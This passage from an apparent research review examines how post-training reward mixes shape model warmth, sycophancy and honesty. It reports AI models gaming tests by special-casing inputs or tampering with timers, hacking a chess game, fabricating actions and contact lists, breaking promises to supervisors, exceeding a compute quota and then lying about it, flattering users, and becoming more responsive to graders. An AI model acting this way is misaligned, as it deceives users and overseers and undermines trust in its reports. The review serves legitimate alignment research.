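Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the best-known experiment on tone itself, published in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then used SFT to train five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

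An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions. The instructions are to offer reassurance, write informally, use "we" where it fits, and validate the user's feelings. Warmth in this experiment therefore includes emotional validation, which can count as sycophancy on ELEPHANT.

The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong 4–35% of the time, depending on the test. The warm models made more errors in every condition:

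| What the user's message contains | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and admiration or deference | 5.2 points |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points probably describes particular models and tests, since several of these averages fall below it. The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher when the user expressed a false belief, but it was also about 7 points higher when the user expressed no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to go along with the user.

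Several checks make a trivial explanation less likely. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of maths and broad knowledge, except that the small Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Most importantly, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't have to make a model less accurate.

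All of this training was SFT, so the experiment doesn't show that a preference reward makes models warm, or that warmth gained from one would reduce accuracy as much. A reward model can score a warm correction above a warm mistake, whereas SFT only trains the model to imitate examples. The results show that a model can become less accurate as it becomes warmer, even without any reward for agreeing. The persona selection model predicts a similar link. If gentle, reassuring people in the pretraining text also tend to avoid contradicting others, training a model to sound like them could teach it both habits.

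### How much of the cost comes from warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the *Nature* study had no control trained on the original, unrewritten replies. They rebuilt the dataset at nearly ten times the size and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on the original replies and, separately, on the warm rewrites. Both studies drew questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, but the newer one used multiple choice for the last two, while the *Nature* study asked for free-text answers. On these three tests, the newer study's models lost an average of 5.9 points of accuracy after training on the warm replies, slightly less than the 6.3 points they lost after training on the originals.

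This is a serious objection for small models, but it doesn't explain why cold training left the larger models in the *Nature* study unharmed. The much larger dataset may also have made forgetting worse. Both findings could be right if fine-tuning itself caused most of the harm in one study and warmth caused most of it in the other. Shi and colleagues' main test can show little about sycophancy, because their models chose the answer that went against the user's view only 4–6% of the time before training and so had little room to get worse.

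Their own results also suggest that uniform warmth can make a model less honest. They made another version of the data in which the tone varied by task, for example direct for maths, firm against false claims and warm for emotional support. They then ran MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it states when asked neutrally. The models with the adaptive tone were more honest than the uniformly warm ones in all six comparisons, by 3 to 29 points. This is some evidence against choosing one level of warmth for every conversation.

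The two studies also differ on emotional messages. In the *Nature* study, sad messages widened the gap between warm and original models. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions and found that their models' honesty scores rose in all six configurations, while accuracy on one set of medical questions fell in five. So the effect of emotion may depend more on the task than on the model's warmth.

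Only one of their experiments rewarded tone directly. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with reinforcement learning on a reward for empathy, with smaller terms for length and quality. Empathy rose, while honesty and factual recall fell. This method is closer to preference training than SFT is, but they did only one run and included no correctness reward, so the result can't show whether adding one would have prevented the declines.

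### What correctness checks do to wording

A check on the final answer ignores style, but it can still select among styles. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, work out how. Let $\mu(s,x)$ be the starting model's chance of solving problem $x$ when it writes in style $s$. With a drift penalty $\beta$, the best policy uses that style with probability

$$\pi^*(s\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)\,\big[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s,x)\big].$$

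Suppose a model writes plainly half the time and playfully half the time, and is right 80% of the time in the plain style and 60% in the playful one. With a penalty of 0.25, it ends up writing plainly 57% of the time. If both styles were equally accurate, the shares wouldn't change. The formula simplifies by treating style and reasoning as separate parts of a response.

The measured effect of RLVR is also modest. Oh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on school maths and tested how consistently it stayed in a character assigned in the prompt. Its score fell from 3.19 to 3.06 after RLVR, and to 2.53 after SFT on worked solutions. When they added randomly chosen characters to the RLVR prompts, the score rose to 3.41, although the reward still depended only on the answer. Playing a role on request isn't the same as default tone, but the experiment shows that the choice of training prompts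 can preserve a model's range of styles even when the reward doesn't depend on style.

Without a drift penalty, wording can change much further. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as the average divergence between human text and the model's output:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

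A correctness reward provably sets no upper limit on how far a model can drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sets one because it pulls the model toward a fixed set of examples. The proof doesn't establish how much drift usually occurs.

They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that keeping a model's reasoning readable may reduce performance. This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, because their measure also counts confidence in the answer as drift. If people get a problem right 60% of the time, a model that is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of at least 2.1, and one that is right 99.9999% of the time has a drift of at least 4.9, even if every sentence reads normally. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) tries to achieve both readability and performance by combining a verifiable reward with a signal learned from human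 examples. It reports accuracy like that of RLVR, with responses closer to human ones.

Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on school maths. Other models read part of each solution, without seeing the problem, and guessed the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, solutions were harder to follow after RLVR than after SFT. One trained Llama called the price of grooming a dog "the total cost of the dog". For Qwen there was almost no difference. Before training, Qwen could solve many of the problems and the other two could solve very few, so the researchers suggest that drift appears when a model has to discover new ways of reasoning. With only three models, other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

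These findings concern worked solutions, which in large models are often hidden reasoning that users never read. Illegible reasoning makes a model harder to monitor, but the reply that follows can still be clear. Sullivan and Koller also mention users' complaints about replies, with examples of the clipped style some call "Claudish", such as "Merge is owner-gated" for "Only owners can merge". They don't test whether RLVR causes this style.

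Yin and colleagues' models wrote no hidden reasoning, so their results are evidence about replies. The median AlpacaEval reply fell from 668 tokens in the base model to about 440 after training on maths prompts with a verifier, and to 400 after training on the same prompts with a reward model. The shorter replies therefore seem to come mainly from practising maths rather than from the correctness check. The type of reward mattered more with questions from many subjects, where replies were about 90 tokens longer with the reward model than with the verifier.

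### Crossing the mix with measures of tone

No published experiment varies the mix of rewards and then measures tone directly, but Yin and colleagues' design would need only a few changes. Researchers would start from an SFT checkpoint, which already knows how to finish a reply, and give every version the same total amount of training:

- One version trains on maths prompts with a verifier.
- Three versions train on chat prompts. One uses an ordinary reward model, one adds a bonus for warmth and one adds a bonus for bluntness.
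- Three versions train on half maths and half chat, with the verifier for maths and the same three rewards for chat.
- Two versions train on maths and chat in sequence, one in each order, with the ordinary reward model for chat.

Three runs of each version would make 27 runs. Yin and colleagues report 20–27 GPU-hours per run for their small models, so the training would take roughly 540–730 GPU-hours, which many university groups could afford. Saving the chat-only models halfway through would separate the effect of the share of chat from the effect of the amount, without any extra training.

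People should judge warmth by comparing replies of similar length without knowing which model wrote them. The automatic score in the *Nature* study is based on whether a reply is more likely to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues found that this score agreed with people's judgements of which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. Empathy is narrower than warmth, and the *Nature* team did confirm with human raters that its warm models seemed warmer, but the score is too unreliable to be the main outcome. Researchers should also test the same models on ELEPHANT, MASK, objections that give no reasons, and factual questions asked with and without the user expressing sadness or a false belief.

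If preference rewards themselves push models toward flattery, warmth and sycophancy should both rise with the amount of chat training under the ordinary reward model. If the grading criteria matter more, the versions with warmth and bluntness bonuses should differ more from each other than the half-chat and all-chat versions do. Developers would learn most from comparing the half-and-half model trained with the warmth bonus to its chat-only counterpart saved halfway through training, since both would have had the same amount of chat training. If the half-and-half model made fewer factual errors with sad or mistaken users, maths training would be helping a warm model stay accurate in conversation. If it made just as many, developers would need to score correctness on the chat prompts too.

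## Whether trained character survives later task training

Some developers first train a model in how to treat people and then train it on tasks that a program can check. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, for example, goes through RLHF before it trains on tool use and software engineering. The later rewards usually depend on whether the work passes, not on whether the model was honest about how it did the work. Whether the model stays honest should therefore depend mostly on whether honest responses score worse than dishonest ones.

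### How a trait changes when no reward mentions it

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. Suppose a round of training multiplies the probability of each response $y$ by $w(y)$, which averages 1. Let $z(y)$ be 1 if the response shows a trait and 0 if it doesn't. In this simple case, the share of responses with the trait changes by

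$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z).$$

A trait becomes more common if responses that show it tend to score better than the others, and less common if they score worse. If the trait makes no difference to the score, it stays as common as it was. When researchers trained language models with GRPO, estimates from an equation for this effect closely tracked the changes they measured.

The equation shows why the quality of the check matters so much. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its attempts at a coding task, for instance by writing code that recognizes the test inputs. If training used a pass-or-fail score and no drift penalty, in the idealized limit only passing attempts would remain, including any that passed by cheating, and their proportions relative to one another would stay the same.

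| Task and check | Honest attempts that pass | Cheating attempts that pass | Cheating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check catches all cheating | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| The check misses all cheating | 30% | 100% | 27% |
| Same flawed check, harder task | 3% | 100% | 79% |
| Same flawed check, impossible task | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A flawed check does far more damage on hard tasks, which laboratories choose on purpose because easy ones stop providing a training signal. Even a check that catches all cheating discourages the model from admitting that it couldn't finish, because an attempt that ends in that admission fails. A right-or-wrong score discourages "I don't know" in the same way.

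The starting rate matters too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers a behaviour that occurs in a share $\pi$ of responses and scores $g$ standard deviations above the alternatives. Relative to the group average, the behaviour scores $g(1-\pi)$ and the alternatives score $-g\pi$. GRPO pushes on each in proportion to how often it occurs, so the behaviour gains $g\pi(1-\pi)$ and the alternatives lose the same amount. The behaviour's log odds $L$ therefore change at the rate

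$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Under this equation, a behaviour that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. Character training that makes cheating rare would delay its return, but wouldn't prevent it if cheating still paid.

The report is also relevant to the claim that most of a model's character is in place after SFT. The developers agree that the SFT checkpoint is informative, but they found that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how common a behaviour is. They predicted these changes more accurately by combining the behaviour's starting rate with its advantage under the reward.

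### Rewarding a model for breaking its own rule

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested what happens when later training rewards something that character training forbade. The researchers started from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and wrote constitutions with five rules. The three serious rules were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were to prefer certain cheeses and to prefer America. The original model had neither preference, so these two rules made it easy to see how much the model had learned from character training.

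The model first learned from synthetic documents about the rules, then imitated answers that followed them. Finally, the model went through 60 steps of GRPO, in which a judge model scored its answers against the constitution. Afterwards it almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies.

The researchers then trained both the original and the character-trained models on coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They measured cheating with ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or special-casing the tests. On one part of the benchmark, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat. In the paper's other arm, training rewarded a different kind of rule-breaking, and character training slowed the models' learning of it but did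 not prevent it.

The character-trained models kept some restraint outside coding. School of Reward Hacks is a set of single-turn tasks whose prompts describe an exploitable scoring rule, such as grading a thank-you note by counting phrases like "grateful". These models exploited such rules about half as often as the original model, even after both had learned to cheat at coding.

On a second part of ImpossibleBench, which uses larger software projects, the character-trained models cheated about as often as the original model even before any training that rewarded cheating. They had little trained restraint to lose on those tasks, so the difference between the two settings may not mean that the reward eroded character in one and left it intact in the other. The character training seems to have worked mainly on prompts similar to those it used.

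The run most useful to a developer choosing a mix combined the two kinds of training. Questions about the constitution, scored by the judge, made up about a quarter of each step's tokens, and some of them concerned gaming a metric. The models still cheated on ImpossibleBench as much as they had without these questions. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that more of this data, or constitution training in multi-step coding tasks, might work better. Until someone tests that, it seems unwise to assume that rewarding good conduct in conversation will preserve it in coding tasks.

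Some of the erosion happened without rewards for cheating. The preference for America often weakened during later training even when nothing rewarded the opposite preference, while the cheese preference mostly survived. Lying on the honesty test MASK rose in one of the character-trained models after the cheating runs. It also rose after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made exploitable.

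The bug-fixing result gives only a weak reason to doubt that sound checks are harmless. Those tasks may contain accidental flaws, and lying had already returned close to its original rate during the last step of character training, before any coding. The experiments used a single 20-billion-parameter model, and each constitution went through character training only once. Every task in the cheating runs was exploitable, which is much worse than a normal training mix.

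### Whether cheating turns into wider misconduct

In an Anthropic experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model that learned to exploit flaws in the checks on its coding tasks also attempted sabotage. The tasks came from Anthropic's own production training, so the flaws were real.

Their attempts to repair the model are directly relevant to the mix of rewards. Ordinary RLHF safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in tests that resembled chat, but it remained misaligned in agentic tasks. Measuring its character in conversation alone would have made the repair look successful. The team reported three remedies that did work:

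- preventing the reward hacking itself, which removes the behaviour that the misconduct grew from
- making the prompts in RLHF safety training more varied
- telling the model during training that exploiting the check is acceptable, which is known as inoculation prompting

The second remedy suggests that the range of situations in preference training can matter more than how much of the mix is preference training. However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which inoculation prompting still led to undesirable generalization. Khursheed and colleagues cite a study by Jose and Stastny that tried to convey the same permission through training documents, but the documents didn't prevent wider misalignment once the model had learned to hack.

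Reward hacking also does not always lead to wider misconduct. A smaller experiment, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that misalignment spread in a 7B Olmo model that had learned to hack. In Khursheed and colleagues' runs, however, severe misalignment of this kind stayed near zero, although harmful actions in a separate test of agents rose slightly. One plausible reason is that Khursheed and colleagues started from a model already trained as an assistant, while Anthropic started from a pretrained model with no settled assistant character to protect it. The two projects differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

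Preventing reward hacking is the most direct remedy, but penalizing it can backfire. If a monitor catches only some hacks, training will favour the ones it misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose confining what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models, this also removed some hacks the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task.

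### Opposite beliefs about the grader

A model can also behave well throughout training for a reason that won't last. If it is honest because it expects the grader to reward honesty, it behaves like a model that is honest because its developers want it to be. The two behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

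Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, built a test out of such conflicts. They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it, or recognize a test and act accordingly. Instead they changed what the model believed:

1. They invented a world in which the grader rewards one harmless coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. In one version, the grader rewards single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership wants double ones.
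2. A language model turned each side's preference into about 4,600 articles, memos and other documents. The documents described what was rewarded or preferred, but never showed an AI system acting on it.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each style appeared.

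The second authority is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader rewards might infer that users want the same thing. Let $R_1$ be how often a style appears when the grader prefers it and the other authority prefers the opposite, and $R_2$ how often it appears when the preferences are swapped. The measure is

$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

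The team first tried the method on models whose loyalties they knew, three copies of gpt-oss-120b trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right loyalty in most cases, but on three of four tests the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader, as the original model already had. The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning to cheat seems to make a model more responsive to the grader in general, though the size of the effect varies widely between models.

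They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three coding styles and every pairing of four authorities. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

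The same method can test honesty. In one task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
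|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing, rather than the opposite, made the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise about twice as high and the late checkpoint's odds 68 times as high. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not cause that dishonesty. Believing that the grader rewards finishing barely changed the rate. Believing the opposite made the model honest, even though the documents that taught it this belief also said that OpenAI's leadership preferred finishing. So late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

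This result shows that long training on tasks can make a model's conduct depend more on what it believes about grading. It doesn't show that task training erodes trained honesty, because nobody had trained these checkpoints to be honest. Some of the increase could come from later checkpoints absorbing documents better or reasoning for longer, but Højmark and colleagues checked both explanations and found that neither adequately accounted for it.

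The result also suggests that the order of training may matter. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against scheming generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. If the same holds for character training, then doing it after a long run on checkable tasks may partly teach the model what graders look for. A late preference stage would then improve the model's behaviour more in tests than elsewhere.

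The measurements all come from coding and agentic tasks, where passing tests is an obvious goal, so it is unclear how far the results apply to conversation. Højmark and colleagues point out that a chat model trained with RLHF may instead be most aware of what is rewarded in conversation. Training with both verifiable and preference rewards could produce a model that attends to one grader in code and another in chat.

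### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

The o3 measurements show a trend but not which part of training caused it. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a method that attributes changes in how common a trait is to separate training pressures. They checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. A developer could use such measurements to address the pressure that makes a bad trait more common, instead of penalizing the trait after it appears.

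The framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. This is a mathematical version of the earlier argument about general habits and narrow tricks.

The equation from the Beam report gives a rough idea of how many kinds of task it might take for a general habit of reward-seeking to take over before task-specific tricks do. Suppose that 5% of responses on each kind of task use a trick that works only there, that 0.1% of responses across all tasks reason about what the grader rewards, and that both raise the score equally. With few kinds of task, the tricks take over first because they start out more common. Doubling the number of kinds halves the practice each trick gets but leaves the general habit's practice unchanged, so beyond about 40 kinds, the general habit takes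 over first. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model, where reward-seeking takes over if there is enough variety, however rare it was at the start.

Both calculations assume that thinking about the grader raises the score, which still depends largely on how many of the checks are flawed.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to repeat the o3 result on an open model and found no effect. It used the same method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after the RLVR stage. So a stage called RLVR doesn't automatically produce a reward-seeker. This doesn't contradict the o3 finding, because Olmo 3 is a smaller model with a much more modest training run, and part of its final stage consists of judged chat. A model also needs some information about graders before it can learn to produce what they reward.

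Olmo 3 does seem to have acquired some awareness of being tested. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, remarks about being tested were almost absent during pretraining, rose substantially with SFT, collapsed with DPO and rose again with RLVR. They roughly doubled between two 32B Think models that differ only in about three extra weeks of the final stage. On vigji's evidence, Olmo 3 noticed tests but did not act to please the grader. The drop during DPO and the subsequent rise suggest that preference training can suppress such remarks and later training on checkable tasks can bring them back.

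### What has lasted through further training

Khursheed and colleagues review several cases in which trained behaviour survived. The closest match to later task training is a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, which found that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further capability training. A team at Anthropic reported that the effects of training on documents about a constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that stage rewarded harmlessness, so it hardly conflicted with the constitution. OpenAI's trait-trained model also kept more of its good behaviour than its comparison model did when fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

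However, Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that some effects of alignment training given before post-training were lost during capability training. In another study, a small fraction of conflicting examples erased such effects. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that character lasts when later training doesn't reward its opposite. This fits the Price equation but can't be the whole explanation, because the preference for America eroded in their own runs without any reward against it.

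A penalty on drift is the obvious defence against that kind of unrewarded change. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives for fine-tuning small models on harmless material, including school maths, while keeping the data and the model the same. It measured persona drift by how often the models endorsed statements typical of the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

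After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training, endorsement had clearly increased with SFT and DPO, and had also increased with a form of inoculation prompting. When the objective included a drift penalty, endorsement showed no statistically significant change at any training budget. ORPO, which combines imitation with preference pairs, did equally well on this measure.

The finding supports using drift penalties to preserve a persona, but with important reservations. None of the six methods was reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward (RLVR), so the result applies to RLVR only by analogy. Agreeing with unpleasant statements is also very different from lying to a supervisor. And the penalty didn't protect the models in every respect. When a Llama model was trained on school maths with the penalty, attempts to get round its refusals succeeded 11.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% with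 plain SFT, averaged over training budgets.

The protection can also reduce gains on the new task. ORPO reached 60.0% on school maths at the largest budget, while inoculation prompting reached 73.5%, and the researchers describe the gains with the drift penalty as more conservative. The impossible coding task from earlier, where only cheating passes and the model starts by cheating 10% of the time, shows the trade-off in reinforcement learning. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, a drift penalty of 1 would hold cheating to 23%, but a penalty of 0.25 would let it rise to 86%. At 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the model would cheat practically every time. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but a penalty strong enough to restrain cheating would also restrain the skills that the developer wants, because it applies to both kinds of change.

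### When checkable training erodes character

Trained character is most at risk when breaking a rule raises the score and honest work rarely passes. A long run with a weak drift penalty increases the risk. Under those conditions, earlier character training seems at best to delay the loss, and adding judged conversations to the mix may not help. A more direct approach would keep the ratio of the two rewards the same but change what the check measures on the coding tasks, failing solutions that cheat and giving some credit for an honest report of failure.

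A trait that has little effect on the score should be much more likely to survive. Whether a model flatters people rarely affects whether it solves a maths problem, so sound checks on such problems put little pressure on that trait. Tülu 3's final stage fits this expectation. It used correctness checks and no judged chat, and it moved each of the three sycophancy scores by 1.5 points or less. Honesty is more exposed than warmth or flattery because tasks regularly test it. A model that can't finish a job has to either admit it or hide it, and a check on the result alone gives no credit for admitting it.

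## What personality changes between model releases show

Most controlled experiments on reward mixes use small models. Large commercial models give weaker evidence, because a new release usually changes both the data and the rewards, and sometimes the base model too. In a few cases, though, the developer explained part of what it had changed, or the model's character changed enough for outsiders to measure.

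### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

The clearest disclosed case of a changed reward mix is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In one widely shared exchange, ChatGPT told a user that a plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius.

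OpenAI gave two explanations within days. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second describes how OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on several signals at once, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the response. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to memory and data freshness, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

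*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reproduces a comment by Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, that this was the first time the company had added a reward of this kind. The first explanation mentions thumbs data as a normal part of training, so the separate reward was probably new, rather than the data. Thumbs data may also reward shared misconceptions, because the person who presses the button usually wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues suspected that human comparisons reward shared misconceptions too.

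OpenAI says that each change looked beneficial when tested individually. A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before reinforcement learning, and the drift penalty is 0.05. The primary reward is 0.5 lower for agreeing replies than for correcting ones, and the other signals combined are 0.4 higher. Two proposed changes would each add 0.07 in favour of agreement.

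| Rewards | Net advantage of agreeing | Agreement at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | −0.10 | 5% |
| One change | −0.03 | 19% |
| Both changes | +0.04 | 49% |

Training still makes the model less sycophantic than it was at the start if only one of the changes is made, but more sycophantic if both are. A developer that tested each change separately and didn't measure sycophancy directly could easily miss the problem.

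OpenAI did not require a sycophancy test before launching a model. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test liked it. The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that had become a reward, and a model that has learned to earn approval should do well on a test that measures it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

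By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation), which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

This is good evidence that a change in rewards can quickly make a large model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence about the balance between verifiable and preference rewards. OpenAI doesn't describe its primary signal as a correctness check, so the update may have shifted weight from one kind of judgement to another. The company also calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that the changes "may have played a part". It didn't publish the signals' weights or a run without the thumbs reward.

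### More reasoning training and more guesses in o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 as a successor to o1, its first full reasoning model. At launch, the company said it had increased training compute by another order of magnitude. In the system card published the same day, OpenAI (2025) attributes the reasoning ability of both models to large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but doesn't specify the rewards or their proportions.

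The card reports results on two tests of factual knowledge: PersonQA, which has questions about people, and SimpleQA, which has short questions on many subjects. OpenAI gives the shares of right answers and hallucinations. For o1, these don't add up to 100%, and the remainder is probably the share of questions the model didn't answer.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
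| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1 (33% versus 16%), which news reports at the time focused on, but it also gave more right answers. If the remaining questions were left unanswered, o3 attempted 29 more questions per 100 than o1, and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI similarly says that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims and more false ones, but that it needs more research to understand the cause.

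Whether this made o3 worse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. About 41% of the additional answers were right, so on these questions o1 is better for a user who wants an answer only when it is at least 50% likely to be right, while o3 is better for someone who loses nothing by a wrong guess.

The pattern is what one would expect if scoring only correctness favours guessing, so longer training on verifiable rewards is a plausible explanation for o3's guessing. It isn't established, because Tu and colleagues found that imitating a reasoning model's solutions can have the same effect, and OpenAI's card doesn't separate the effects of imitation from those of reinforcement learning.

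Users also reported that o3 claimed to have done things it hadn't. Transluce, a research nonprofit, found that a pre-release version often claimed to have run code on a laptop it could not have used. *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, a collection of users' experiences, quotes Peter Wildeford's complaint that the model tried to slip made-up information into his email drafts. In a long-running project where AI agents work together on practical goals, o3 made up a 93-person contact list, a phone, a budget and merchandise sales, according to AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*.

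These reports don't establish how often o3 did this, or how much more often than o1. Transluce also suggested an explanation that has little to do with rewards. OpenAI removes a model's reasoning from earlier turns, so a model asked to explain how it got an earlier answer may no longer have that reasoning, and may make up a plausible story instead.

Cheating on tasks is easier to connect to verifiable rewards. METR, an independent evaluator, detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of o3's task attempts. When asked to speed up a piece of graphics code, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by replacing the timer. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a test by Palisade Research in which models had to beat a chess program far too strong for them. The o3 model hacked the game in 88% of runs, while o1-preview, an early version of o1, tried to in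 36%.

But o3 schemed less than o1 in Apollo Research's tests, although it still deceived people sometimes. In one case it raised a computing quota from 100 credits to 500 against instructions, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the limit. Apollo later found that o3 checkpoints became more responsive to graders, but those experiments didn't use the released model.

### GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and the complaints of coldness

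After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added a reward aimed directly at sycophancy. According to the GPT-5 system card from August 2025, the company scored responses for sycophancy on conversations that resembled real use and used the scores as a reward signal. On OpenAI's own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early measurements of real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

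Many users found GPT-5 cold and terse and asked for GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. About a week after the launch, the company made GPT-5 friendlier with small touches such as "Good question", and said that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. In November it released GPT-5.1 and described the fast version as warmer by default.

The measured fall in sycophancy supports the view that grading criteria matter more than the ratio of verifiable to preference rewards. OpenAI disclosed a new criterion targeting sycophancy, and the behaviour became less common. But GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in more than this reward, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the reward. The training and test scores may also have used similar criteria, in which case the test could overstate how much the model improved elsewhere.

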